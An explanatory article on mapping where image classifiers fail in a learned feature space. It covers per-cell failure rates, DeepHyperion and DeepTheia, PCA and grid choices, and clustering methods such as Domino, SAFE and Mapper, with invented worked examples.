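# Mapping where image classifiers fail in a learned feature space

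## What a failure map shows and where the method came from

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pizza" or the digit 5. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A failure map is more detailed and shows which kinds of images the classifier gets wrong. It arranges images by their visual properties, divides the arrangement into cells and gives a failure rate for each cell.

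Suppose a digit classifier reaches 99% accuracy on 10,000 test images. Its 100 errors may be unrelated, or nearly all of them may be digits written with a thin pen. The accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case anyone who writes with a thin pen will keep running into the fault. In the slides of a conference talk, Riccio, Gambi and colleagues (2021) summed up the usual assessment as three data sets, one network and the line "ACC = 0.95".

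The groups at risk from a classifier's failures can be patients. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings on classifiers of skin lesions. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) found that leading models perform noticeably worse on darker skin, which was scarce in the training data. Vieira and colleagues (2025) showed that skin-lesion classifiers consistently do worse on melanoma, the minority class in the standard benchmarks.

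### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 255, so a digit classifier receives 784 numbers. The classifier is a neural network, which passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones using weights learned in training. Many layers in a typical image network are convolutional. In these, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles a pattern such as an edge. Deeper layers combine these values to detect larger shapes and textures.

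The layers near the end of the network reduce the picture to a single list of numbers, called the feature vector. Pictures with similar content tend to have similar feature vectors, even when their pixels differ a lot. For example, shifting a handwritten 5 two pixels to the left changes hundreds of pixel values but may barely change the feature vector. Feature vectors are therefore better than raw pixels for sorting images by kind. However, a single number in the vector seldom corresponds to a property with a name, such as slant or stroke thickness.

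The last layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and raw scores of 4, 3 and 1, softmax gives 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the classifier returns the first label. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, interpret the softmax output as confidence in each class. A classifier can still be wrong when the softmax value for the label it returns is 0.99.

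Software testers call a wrong answer a misbehaviour. For an image classifier, this means that the predicted label differs from the expected label, which is the one the image should receive. The term is broader than "misclassification" because testers apply the same methods to systems that don't return labels, such as a lane-keeping system that steers a car off the road. A correct label with low confidence does not count as a misbehaviour.

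### A map of 1,000 images

To draw a failure map, a tester takes two or more measurements of every image, divides the range of each measurement into intervals, and puts each image into the cell where its intervals meet. A cell's misbehaviour probability is the fraction of its images on which the classifier misbehaves. The base failure rate is the same fraction for all images in the map.

The following counts are invented. A classifier labels 1,000 handwritten digits and gets 50 wrong, a base failure rate of 5%. The tester has measured the digits' stroke thickness and slant and split each range into two intervals, which makes four cells. The last column shows how the 50 errors would be distributed if the classifier failed at the same rate in every cell.

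| Cell | Images | Errors | Misbehaviour probability | Errors if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, upright | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 20 |
| Thick, slanted | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 15 |
| Thin, upright | 240 | 7 | 2.9% | 12 |
| Thin, slanted | 60 | 36 | 60.0% | 3 |
| Whole map | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 50 |

The thin, slanted digits make up 6% of the images and account for 72% of the errors. The classifier fails on 1.5% of the other 940 images. If the errors had been distributed as in the last column, the accuracy would still be 95%, but the map would add no information.

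Measuring both thickness and slant shows more here than measuring either alone. A tester who sorted the digits only by thickness would find 43 errors among 300 thin digits (14.3%), and one who sorted only by slant would find 39 errors among 360 slanted digits (10.8%). Both rates are far enough above 5% to raise some suspicion, but neither is close to 60%, because each group includes many digits that are only thin or only slanted, and the classifier rarely gets those wrong.

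The example also shows how much a classifier's measured accuracy depends on the mix of images in the test set. Suppose the classifier is used at an office where 30% of the digits are thin and slanted, and the other kinds keep the same proportions relative to one another. The failure rate then rises from 5% to about 19%. A developer can calculate this in advance from the failure rate of each cell, provided that the classifier fails as often on images within a cell at the office as it did in the test.

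The unweighted average of a map's cell failure rates can differ greatly from the classifier's overall failure rate. The mean of the four cell rates is 16.2%, more than three times the base failure rate, because the small cell counts as much as the large ones. Weighting each cell by its number of images gives the overall rate.

A high rate also doesn't identify a cause. The 60 thin, slanted digits might all have come from one faulty scanner, in which case the scanner, not the pen strokes, would have caused the errors. The developer still has to examine the images in the cell to find out.

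### From robot designs to learned axes

The idea of such a map came from work on search algorithms. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) objected that conventional optimisation returns only one or a few best solutions. With their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the user chooses a performance measure and some dimensions of interest, and the algorithm looks for the best solution in every cell of the space those dimensions define. In their example, a user designing robots might look for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight. They called such methods illumination algorithms because the results show what performance is attainable in each part of the space.

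Mouret and Clune also pointed out that some cells may stay empty. A robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may have failed to find one. Blank cells on a map of images are ambiguous in the same way. Their paper was a preliminary draft with experiments they meant to redo, but later testing work adopted the algorithm and does not depend on those results.

DeepHyperion (2021) applied illumination search to testing neural networks. For each cell of the map, Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for the input that made the system misbehave or came closest to doing so. They tested a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car. People defined the map's axes. Three of the researchers inspected digits, named the properties that varied between them, and tested formulas for measuring those properties. For example, they measured boldness by counting the pixels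 with a value above 127.

A failure map has to show how common failures are in each cell. A map of this sort, with one extreme example per cell, can only show where failure is possible. DeepHyperion therefore also calculated a misbehaviour probability for each cell by dividing the number of failing inputs by the number of all inputs that the search had generated there.

*Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) includes a four-by-four map of digits, with discontinuity on one axis and boldness on the other. Circles mark the misclassified examples. The failures occupy the row of thin strokes and also appear among bold strokes with moderate breaks. Because people defined the axes, a reader can use them to describe the weakness in words, but the circles don't show failure rates.

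That paper introduced DeepHyperion-CS, which favors inputs that have already helped fill the map. The researchers reported that it was up to 65% more efficient than its predecessor at finding failures and exploring the space. The paper's manuscript dates from May 2021 and the journal issue from 2023.

Both tools needed people to find suitable properties and a formula for each. This is feasible for pen strokes but much harder for photographs, since no obvious formula describes how one picture of a pizza differs from another. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026) removed this requirement in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. Their tool, DeepTheia, computes its axes from feature vectors taken from either the classifier under test or another trained network, so the axes no longer have names. The researchers acknowledged that single learned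 features could be hard to interpret, but expected that people would recognise the images within one cell as belonging together.

DeepTheia predates its journal paper. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024), a doctoral thesis accepted in April 2024, already describes the tool, its trials on digits and photographs, and a study with human assessors.

Meanwhile, computer vision researchers developed error slice discovery, the search for coherent groups of images on which a classifier does markedly worse. Konforti and colleagues trace this work from GEORGE (2020) to Spotlight and Domino (both 2022) and later methods. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adopts a definition that requires images with a certain attribute to have a far higher error rate than images of the same class without it.

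In the testing papers, a "feature map" is a grid of the kind described here, but in most writing on neural networks it is the output of a convolutional layer, the array of numbers that one filter produces as it slides over the picture. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) concerns the convolutional kind, though its title could equally describe DeepHyperion. The term "failure map" avoids this confusion. "Feature" also has two meanings. In the DeepHyperion papers it means a property that a person can recognise, a usage from evolutionary computation and robotics, while in DeepTheia it means a quantity derived from the inner layers of a network.

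### The classifiers in the DeepTheia experiments

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested DeepTheia on three classifiers. Two of them classify handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both use the same small convolutional network from the software library Keras. The strong version misclassified 89 of the test images, an accuracy of 99.11%.

The researchers deliberately weakened the other version by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, from 0.001 to 0.000001. They took this fault from a published catalogue of real mistakes in deep learning systems and kept the rest of the configuration, including the 12 passes over the training data. The weakened version was 88.12% accurate, with 1,188 errors. When a classifier supplies the feature vectors for its own map, a poor classifier may produce a poor map, and having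 both versions lets the researchers compare the two cases directly.

The third classifier is ResNet50, a much larger network that came pretrained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet50's accuracy is 81.17%.

These figures cover all the classes together, whereas each DeepTheia map covers only one, so a map's base failure rate can differ a good deal from the classifier's overall error rate. The published evidence for DeepTheia covers only the digit 5 from MNIST and the classes "pizza" and "teddy" from ImageNet. Zohdinasab and colleagues also used the digit 5 in the DeepHyperion study and mentioned similar results for other digits, but left out the numbers.

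The digit classifier in the DeepHyperion study scored 99.8%, but it came from a separate training run with a different learning rate, so its results and DeepTheia's do not describe the same network. In DeepTheia's retraining experiment, the starting accuracies are 99.25% for MNIST and about 79.2% for ImageNet, not 99.11% and 81.17%. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Part of the ImageNet difference may come from a change in test images, because they moved some of the test photographs into the retraining set and measured accuracy on the rest.

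## Turning learned features into a grid of cells

To place an image on the map, DeepTheia first runs it through a feature extractor, which produces a feature vector that can contain thousands of numbers. It then reduces these to two using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises many measurements in a few. It divides the range of each number into 25 intervals, which makes a grid of 25 × 25 = 625 cells, and puts the image in the matching cell.

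A tester using this method has to choose which network supplies the feature vectors, which images to fit PCA on, how many principal components to keep and where to put the boundaries between cells. Different choices can produce very different maps from the same images and classifier.

### Choosing the extractor

Zohdinasab and colleagues took feature vectors either from the classifier under test or from VGG16, an image network developed by the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. For the classifier under test, they suggest using the output of the last fully connected layer before the softmax. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on all the outputs of the previous layer. This suggestion is ambiguous for ResNet50, because the network's only fully connected layer computes the 1,000 raw scores. Feature vectors usually come from the layer before it, which outputs 2,048 numbers.

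The VGG16 features came from the network's last pooling layer. Pooling layers shrink the output of convolutional layers by keeping one value, such as the largest, from each small patch. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, VGG16's last pooling layer outputs 512 values at each of 7 × 7 positions, which form a feature vector of 25,088 numbers. VGG16 takes colour images, so a tester has to convert greyscale images of digits before using it.

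Feature vectors from the classifier under test take almost no extra computation, since the classifier already produces them when it labels an image. They are also directly connected to its errors, because the classifier calculates its raw scores from the feature vector alone. Two images with nearly the same vector will therefore almost always get the same label, and if both show pizzas, that label is right for both or wrong for both. This favours maps in which each cell contains only correctly labelled images or only mislabelled ones. PCA weakens the connection, because two images can match in the two numbers it keeps and differ in everything else.

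One drawback is that a poor classifier, such as the weakened digit classifier, may produce a poor map. Retraining also changes the feature vectors, so maps made with the old and new classifiers' features have different axes. To compare the two classifiers cell by cell, a developer has to keep the old one as the extractor for both.

An external extractor stays the same when the classifier changes, so a developer can use it to put several classifiers on one map. Zohdinasab and colleagues recommend it for the early phase of development, when the classifier may still be weak. However, an external network may respond strongly to properties unrelated to the classifier's errors. For instance, VGG16's last pooling layer preserves the rough position of each pattern in the frame. The same pizza therefore gives different feature vectors on the left and right of a photograph, and one axis of the map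 may measure little more than its position.

An external network can still share training data with the classifier being studied. VGG16's standard weights come from training on ImageNet, as do ResNet50's, so both networks learned to recognize pizzas and teddies from much the same images. With handwritten digits, the concern is that a network trained on photographs may miss small differences between pen strokes.

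Other testing tools also use features from pretrained networks. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, presented SAFE, which uses a model pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from images that caused errors. Those images are enough to sort errors into kinds, but a failure map also needs the images the classifier labelled correctly. Without them, every filled cell would have a failure rate of 100%.

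VGG16 dates from 2014, and Zohdinasab and colleagues list newer alternatives for future work, including vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Because the procedure only requires a list of numbers for each image, a network trained on unlabelled images, or on images paired with captions, could also replace VGG16 without changing the later steps. The quality of the resulting map would still need to be tested.

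### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which a set of feature vectors varies most. It starts from the average vector x̄ of n images and computes the covariance matrix:

C = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_j (x_j − x̄)(x_j − x̄)ᵀ

Here x_j is the feature vector of image j. The diagonal of C contains the variance of each number in the vector, and the other entries measure how strongly two numbers rise and fall together. The principal components are the vectors v_i of length 1 that satisfy

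C v_i = λ_i v_i

in order of λ_i, starting with the largest. The value λ_i is the variance of the images along v_i, and any two components are at right angles. An image with feature vector x then has this coordinate on axis i:

l_i = v_i · (x − x̄)

The value on learned axis i is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the feature vector, after subtracting the average vector. The weights are the entries of v_i.

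As a small example, take an invented extractor that outputs only three numbers. Over all images, their averages are 4, 6 and 2 and their variances are 5, 5 and 0.5. The covariance of the first two numbers is 4, and the third varies independently of both. PCA then gives these components:

| Component | Direction | Variance (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 9 |
| v₂ | (0.707, −0.707, 0) | 1 |
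| v₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

An image with the feature vector (7, 7, 4) differs from the average by (3, 1, 2). Its coordinates on the map are

l₁ = 0.707 × 3 + 0.707 × 1 = 2.83

l₂ = 0.707 × 3 − 0.707 × 1 = 1.41

and its third number has no effect on either. The share of the variance that two components keep is (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the λ values, in this case 10 / 10.5 or about 95%.

PCA takes no account of the classifier's errors, so discarding even a small share of the variance can hide a fault. Suppose the classifier fails on exactly those images whose third number is above 3. If that number follows a normal distribution, about 8% of the images lie above 3. These images are equally common in every part of the map, so every cell has an expected failure rate of about 8%. The fault would then be invisible on a map that keeps 95% of the variance, even though one discarded number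 describes it perfectly. The image in the example is one of the failures. Its third number is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, while its map coordinates are only 0.9 and 1.4 standard deviations from the centre.

PCA doesn't guarantee that the directions in which images vary most are related to the errors, though on a successful map they are. A tester could instead use a method that takes the errors into account, such as linear discriminant analysis, which would look for the direction that best separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. With only two groups, it yields a single axis. It also needs plenty of errors, and the strong digit classifier made only 89 across all ten digits. With so few errors and so many numbers per image, the method could find a direction that separates the groups by chance, so the tester would have to check the axis on fresh images.

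Zohdinasab and colleagues describe PCA as "retaining the majority of the information (variance)" but give no percentage for the two components they kept. Two components out of thousands can easily hold less than half of the variance. For example, if 20 directions had equal variance and the rest had none, two components would keep 10%. The λ values give this percentage directly, so publishing it with a map would take little effort.

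PCA is also sensitive to scale. Multiplying one number in the feature vector by ten for every image would multiply its variance by 100, and the first component would probably point more towards it. Analysts often prevent this by dividing each number by its standard deviation before running PCA, but this also gives faint, noisy features the same weight as strong ones. The description of DeepTheia does not mention this rescaling.

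### One class or all classes

Zohdinasab and colleagues fitted PCA separately for each class they mapped, using only that class's training images. MNIST has 5,421 training images of the digit 5, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300. PCA always gives the same result for the same images, so they needed to fit it only once per class and extractor.

The map uses one class because differences between classes would otherwise dominate. Across all ten digits, the greatest variance probably lies between round digits and straight ones. The fives would then crowd into a few cells, and the map would mostly reproduce the labels, which the tester already has. With only fives, the main directions of variance can reflect differences in handwriting.

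Using a separate map for each class also has disadvantages. ImageNet would require 1,000 maps, each with its own axes. If a classifier does poorly on dark photographs of every class, the fault may appear in a different part of each map, and it may not appear at all for a class whose two main directions don't include brightness. A joint map would collect more examples of such a fault. One compromise is to subtract each class's average vector from its examples and then fit PCA on all classes together. This removes the differences between the class averages and still gives every class the same axes.

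### From coordinates to cells

DeepTheia took over its rule for cutting an axis from DeepHyperion. It multiplies the coordinate by a scaling factor α_i and rounds down:

x_i = ⌊α_i · l_i⌋

The result x_i is the cell's index on axis i, and each interval is 1/α_i wide. In the DeepHyperion study, Zohdinasab and colleagues gave the example of setting α to 100 to cut a measurement that ranges from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals. PCA coordinates are centred on zero, so many are negative and get negative indices, which causes no problems.

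In DeepHyperion, the map starts empty and grows during the search. If the first image has the indices (2, 3) and a later one has (5, 1), the map extends from 2 to 5 on one axis and from 1 to 3 on the other. It then has 12 cells, two of which contain an image. Because α stays fixed, no image changes cell during the search. If the boundaries moved, an illumination search would have to pick the best image in each cell again.

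Different runs reach different extremes, so their maps differ in size. To compare them, Zohdinasab and colleagues rescaled the coordinates to a common grid after the search:

x′_i = ⌊GS · (l_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)⌋

GS is the number of intervals per axis, and min_i and max_i are the smallest and largest values on that axis across all the maps being compared. The formula gives indices from 0 to GS − 1 for every value except max_i, which gives GS, so a program has to move an image with that value down into the last cell.

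Suppose the coordinates on one axis range from −12 to 13 and GS is 25. Each interval is 1 unit wide. For an image at 3.4, the formula gives 25 × 15.4 / 25 = 15.4, which puts it in cell 15. Now the search generates an odd image at 63. The range grows from 25 units to 75, and each interval becomes 3 units wide. The image at 3.4 hasn't changed, but the formula now gives 25 × 15.4 / 75 = 5.13, so it moves to cell 5. All the original images are now in cells 0 to 8, the odd image is alone in cell 24, and the 15 cells in between are empty.

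Merging cells can hide a failure region. The new cell 5 covers the coordinates from 3 to 6, which used to be three cells. Suppose each of those held ten images, and the classifier got eight wrong in one cell and none in the other two. The old map had a cell with an 80% failure rate, but the merged cell has 8 errors among 30 images, or 27%.

DeepTheia's maps can have this problem because their limits come from all the inputs in the experimental runs, including generated images. An illumination search also rewards images that reach empty cells, so it tends to produce extreme values. Zohdinasab and colleagues present the moving limits as an advantage because the cells adapt to the actual spread of each extractor's values. This is convenient for comparing extractors whose coordinates have very different sizes, but less so for a developer who wants to return to the same cell a month later.

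A developer can avoid the difficulty by setting the limits before the search, for example at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training images. Images beyond the limits go into the outermost cells. Those cells mix moderately unusual images with bizarre ones, but the other cells keep their width. To place new images on the same map, the developer has to save the average vector and the components along with the limits.

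### Equal widths or equal counts

The rescaling formula makes all the intervals on an axis equally wide. An alternative is to choose boundaries that put an equal share of the images in each interval, which is 4% with 25 intervals. The two rules give very different grids because most images lie near the middle of an axis.

If a coordinate follows a normal distribution and is divided into 25 equal intervals, from three standard deviations below the average to three above, the middle interval contains about 9.6% of the images and each outermost interval about 0.15%. If both axes follow this pattern independently, a map of 1,000 images will have about nine in its central cell and almost certainly none in any given corner cell.

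Equal-count intervals spread the images more evenly and solve the outlier problem, since one image at 63 barely moves any boundary. But on the same normal distribution, the outermost interval would contain every image beyond 1.75 standard deviations, a range that the equal-width rule divides into about five intervals. The unusual images there are often the ones a tester most wants to tell apart. Near the centre, the intervals would be so narrow that almost identical images could fall into different cells.

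Equal counts on each axis also don't ensure equal counts in the cells. PCA makes the two coordinates uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. If the images form a ring, for example, the cells in the middle of the map are empty whether each axis is divided into equal widths or equal counts. When a search generates images, the counts change as it runs, so equal widths give it a stable target. Equal counts are better suited to a fixed collection of images.

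### How many axes and how many intervals

Adding an axis multiplies the number of cells by 25, while the supply of images stays the same:

| Axes | Cells | Average images per cell, from 1,000 images | Images needed for an average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 1.6 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 15,625 | 0.064 | 156,250 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.003 | 3,906,250 |

The MNIST test set contains 892 fives, so even a map with two axes averages fewer than two per cell. In the doctoral thesis, Zohdinasab gives this sparsity as the reason for reducing the feature vectors, because cells with hardly any images provide little information. Other uses of MAP-Elites also involve large feature spaces. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) adapted the algorithm to such spaces by replacing the grid with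 a different way of dividing them.

In the DeepHyperion study, Zohdinasab and colleagues paired their measurements to make the maps easier to display and discuss, and noted that the algorithm works with more than two. They kept two axes for DeepTheia so that they could compare the tools fairly. Neither choice was based on measuring how many axes the images require. Two axes are still practical because a person can take in the whole map at a glance.

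A tester who suspects that the third component matters can avoid a map of 15,625 cells by making a separate map for each pair of components, as DeepHyperion did with its three measurements of digits. Each map has 625 cells and uses all the images, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three properties coincide. The tester could also use more axes with fewer intervals. Four axes with five intervals each also make 625 cells, but each interval is five times as wide.

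Zohdinasab and colleagues also base the number 25 on precedent, citing their earlier work with DeepHyperion-CS, where they found that it gave reasonable detail without making the cells too sparse or too dense. That work used axes such as stroke thickness and road curvature, and there is no particular reason to expect the finding to carry over to principal components of photographs. For DeepTheia they also inspected the maps by eye and confirmed that nearby cells contained similar images. This supports the way the images are ordered, but a 10 × 10 or 40 × 40 grid might have passed the same inspection.

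A grid can be too coarse or too fine. Wide intervals mix images that the classifier handles well with images it handles badly, as in the merged cell with a rate of 27%. Narrow intervals leave too few images in each cell to estimate a rate, and a cell with one image can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. With ResNet50 as the extractor, the training photographs of pizzas filled 276 of the 625 cells. Zohdinasab and colleagues found that around 40% of the cells in their ImageNet maps held a single image, whichever extractor they used. On a 10 × 10 grid, 1,000 images would average ten per cell. A tester can draw the map at several sizes with almost no extra computation, since the feature vectors and components stay the same, and check whether a suspicious group of images stands out at more than one size.

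## Dividing the feature space by clusters, mixtures and graphs

The boundaries of a grid don't depend on where the images lie, so they can split a group of similar images. Suppose 40 similar photographs lie around a corner where four cells meet, ten in each cell, and the classifier gets 32 of them wrong, eight per cell. If each cell also holds 30 other images that the classifier labels correctly, the map shows a failure rate of 20% in all four cells and doesn't reveal the group's rate of 80%. A finer grid might isolate the group, but its cells would hold fewer images on average.

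The alternative is to find groups of images first and base the boundaries on them. Clustering algorithms group images whose feature vectors lie close together, mixture models fit overlapping distributions to the vectors, and graph methods connect small groups that share images. The number of groups doesn't multiply with each added dimension as the number of grid cells does, so these methods can use ten or a hundred dimensions. But the tester has to decide how many groups to look for or how dense a group must be, and the groups can change when new images arrive.

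Some of these methods divide all the images, while others, like SAFE, divide only the misclassified ones. This difference matters more than the choice of algorithm, because calculating a failure rate requires counting the correctly classified images too. Suppose a method finds a cluster of 30 misclassified night photographs. The classifier's failure rate on night photographs is 50% if the test set contains 60 of them, but 1% if it contains 3,000.

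### Mixtures of images, labels and predictions

Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, divides all the images into slices with a Gaussian mixture model. Each slice is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre, a spread and a share of the images, and each image belongs to every slice with some probability. The feature vectors come from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions to place images and text in the same space.

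A mixture fitted to feature vectors alone would group similar images whether or not the classifier treated them alike. Domino therefore also models the expected and predicted labels. In the form given by *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, the algorithm chooses the parameters φ that maximise

ℒ(φ) = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(u_i | S_j) · [P(y_i | S_j) · P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ

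Here u_i is the feature vector of image i, y_i its expected label and ŷ_i the predicted label. P(S_j) is the share of images in slice j, and the other factors are the probabilities of the image's vector and labels within that slice. The exponent γ sets the weight of the labels. At γ = 0 the labels have no effect, and the formula is an ordinary mixture model of the feature vectors.

In an invented example, slices A and B are the same size, and the classifier has labelled a picture of a pizza "potpie". The picture's feature vector fits both slices equally well, and 90% of the images in each slice are pizzas. The classifier's label was "potpie" for 80% of the images in slice A and 5% of those in slice B. With γ = 1, the picture is 16 times as likely to belong to A as to B, which gives A a probability of 94%. With γ = 10, the value used in the chest X-ray experiments described below, the ratio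 is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. This is less extreme than it looks, because the densities of two clouds in a space with many dimensions can also differ by enormous factors, and a small γ would then have almost no effect.

Because the predictions help to form the slices, error rates measured on the same images overstate how often the classifier fails in the worst slices. Even if the errors were random, a large γ would collect some of them in one slice and give it a high error rate. To estimate a failure probability, a tester should fit the mixture to one set of images and measure the error rates on another. The tester should assign the new images to slices by their feature vectors alone, because using their predictions would bring back the same bias.

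### Clusters of failing images

A group at the University of Luxembourg developed two tools that cluster only the images a network gets wrong. HUDD (2021) starts with heatmaps, which record how strongly each neuron contributed to the network's output. For each layer, it measures the distances between the failing images' heatmaps and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. It then keeps the layer with the most compact clusters. SAFE needs no access to the network's inner layers. It uses PCA to reduce each VGG16 feature vector to 100 numbers, then clusters the results with the DBSCAN algorithm.

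DBSCAN groups images that lie in dense regions. An image is a core point if enough other images lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and images that are not within ε of any core point are labelled as noise. The clusters can have any shape, and the tester doesn't have to fix their number. SAFE sorts the distances from each image to its nearest neighbour and sets ε to the distance where the resulting curve bends most sharply. It chooses the number of neighbours a core point needs by the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when images lie much closer to their own cluster than to the others.

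In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 combinations of feature extractor, reduction method and clustering algorithm. They used six networks that perform tasks in cars, such as detecting a driver's gaze or predicting the steering angle. To know the causes of failure in advance, they took images that the networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by darkening or blurring them, or by drawing a mask on the driver's face.

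They measured a cluster's purity as the largest share of its images with the same cause. A cause counted as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. The best combinations took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, reduced them with UMAP, which tries to keep each image near its closest neighbours, and clustered them with DBSCAN. With VGG16 as the extractor, average purity was 94.3% and coverage was 96.7%. With Inception-V3, also pretrained on ImageNet, average purity fell to 90.7% but coverage rose to 100%.

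Median coverage was 85% with UMAP and 55% with PCA or no reduction among combinations that used pretrained extractors without further training. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the difference to UMAP's tendency to pull neighbours into compact, separate groups. They also note that UMAP doesn't preserve density, so the crowding of points on a UMAP plot doesn't reliably show how common a kind of image is.

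Heatmaps did worse than pretrained features on the altered images. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the output, so two blurred faces can produce different heatmaps if one has a shadow over the mouth and the other has one over the eyes. Training the extractors further also lowered purity, because the training images lacked the artificial faults.

Coverage with VGG16, UMAP and DBSCAN fell from 100% to 85% for causes that made up less than 18% of the failing images, and no combination did well on causes below 5%. In the main comparison, the same method produced 174 clusters for 28 covered causes, about six per cause. The researchers accept this redundancy because an engineer can look through a pure cluster quickly.

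Artificial faults are probably easier to separate than natural ones, since blur or darkness changes the whole picture in ways a pretrained network can easily detect. For three of the networks, the researchers also tested failures they hadn't created, which they presumed were caused by simulator settings close to a boundary between classes. The VGG16 combination then reached 87% purity and 100% coverage. However, a cause now only had to be the most common one in some cluster to count as covered, so the two coverage figures are not comparable.

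All these figures measure how well the clusters separate causes, not how often the networks fail. To get failure rates, a tester would have to run the correctly handled images through the same extractor and reduction and count how many land in each cluster. With DBSCAN, an image could count as inside a cluster if it lies within ε of one of the cluster's core points. A mixture model fitted only to errors needs an extra cut-off to exclude images that resemble none of its slices, because each image's probabilities add up to 1 across the slices regardless.

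### A graph of overlapping groups

Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, used Mapper, an algorithm from topology, to divide correctly and incorrectly classified images together. The user chooses one or more numerical properties of the images, called filters, and cuts the range of each into overlapping intervals. The intervals form a rough grid with overlapping cells, and Mapper clusters the images within each cell. Each cluster becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if they share at least one image.

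For a filter with values from a to b, cut into N intervals with overlap p, interval number s runs from

a + (s − 1 − p/2) · Δ to a + (s + p/2) · Δ, where Δ = (b − a) / N

With a range from 0 to 1, four intervals and an overlap of 0.2, the second interval runs from 0.225 to 0.525 and the third from 0.475 to 0.775. An image at 0.5 is in both, so it connects a cluster in one interval with a cluster in the other. Unlike an ordinary grid, overlapping intervals keep a group together when a boundary passes through it.

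In the experiment, a digit classifier labelled 10,000 clean MNIST images with 99.05% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 40.45% on copies with 25% of the pixels randomly flipped. The researchers built a Mapper graph for each of five overlapping training sets of 16,000 images, measuring similarity by 9,472 values from the classifier's inner layers. The filters were the first principal component, the true digit, and the softmax values for the predicted and true digits.

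A second algorithm then grouped nodes that were closely connected and had similar error levels. The researchers kept each group with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%. This is a loose definition of a failure group, since a group with 98% accuracy would qualify. They report 39 failure groups, but the counts for the five graphs were 41, 41, 41, 41 and 37. Together, the groups contained an average of 4,937 of the 16,000 images, including only about ten clean ones.

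Carlsson and colleagues examined three failure groups for the digit 5, all of which the classifier tended to read as 8. Some of the neurons that distinguished these groups from correctly labelled fives responded strongly where noise had closed the open loops of the 5. The groups also differed from one another in ways that a single error rate for noisy fives would have hidden. In one group, the classifier still gave 5 a substantial softmax value, while in the other two it more often suggested 2 or 3 as well as 8.

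Because the method divides all images, each group has a failure rate. But one of the filters is the softmax value for the true digit. The grouping therefore depends on the errors, as in Domino, and nobody can place an unlabelled image on the graph directly. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to recognise members of each failure group from the inner-layer values. For the images they recognised, the network's answer was replaced with the group's true digit. On 10,000 newly corrupted images, accuracy rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. The noise was new, but the underlying digits were the same MNIST test images used to build the groups, so the gain may not carry over to new handwriting.

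### Accuracy by location in a generator's latent space

The feature space can also be the latent space of an image generator, which contains the lists of numbers from which the generator produces pictures. Nearby lists usually give similar pictures. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) measured how a digit classifier's accuracy changes with location in the latent space of the generator StyleGAN2. They trained the generator on MNIST digits, half of them clean and half blurred and noisy.

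Their method finds the latent dimensions that affect the classifier most. It calculates how much a small change in each dimension would alter the classifier's output for a generated image's true class, then averages the results over many images. Moving along the highest-ranked dimensions added noise, bent the strokes or hid part of the digit. The researchers then chose a central point typical of correctly labelled images and measured accuracy at increasing distances from it.

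Accuracy fell with distance from the centre, and faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one also trained on corrupted digits. Far from the centre, digits such as 3 and 9 were harder to classify than 0 and 7. How accuracy changed with distance depended on the choice of dimensions. With most or all of them, accuracy didn't fall steadily, so Le Coz and colleagues recommended using fewer, for example 100.

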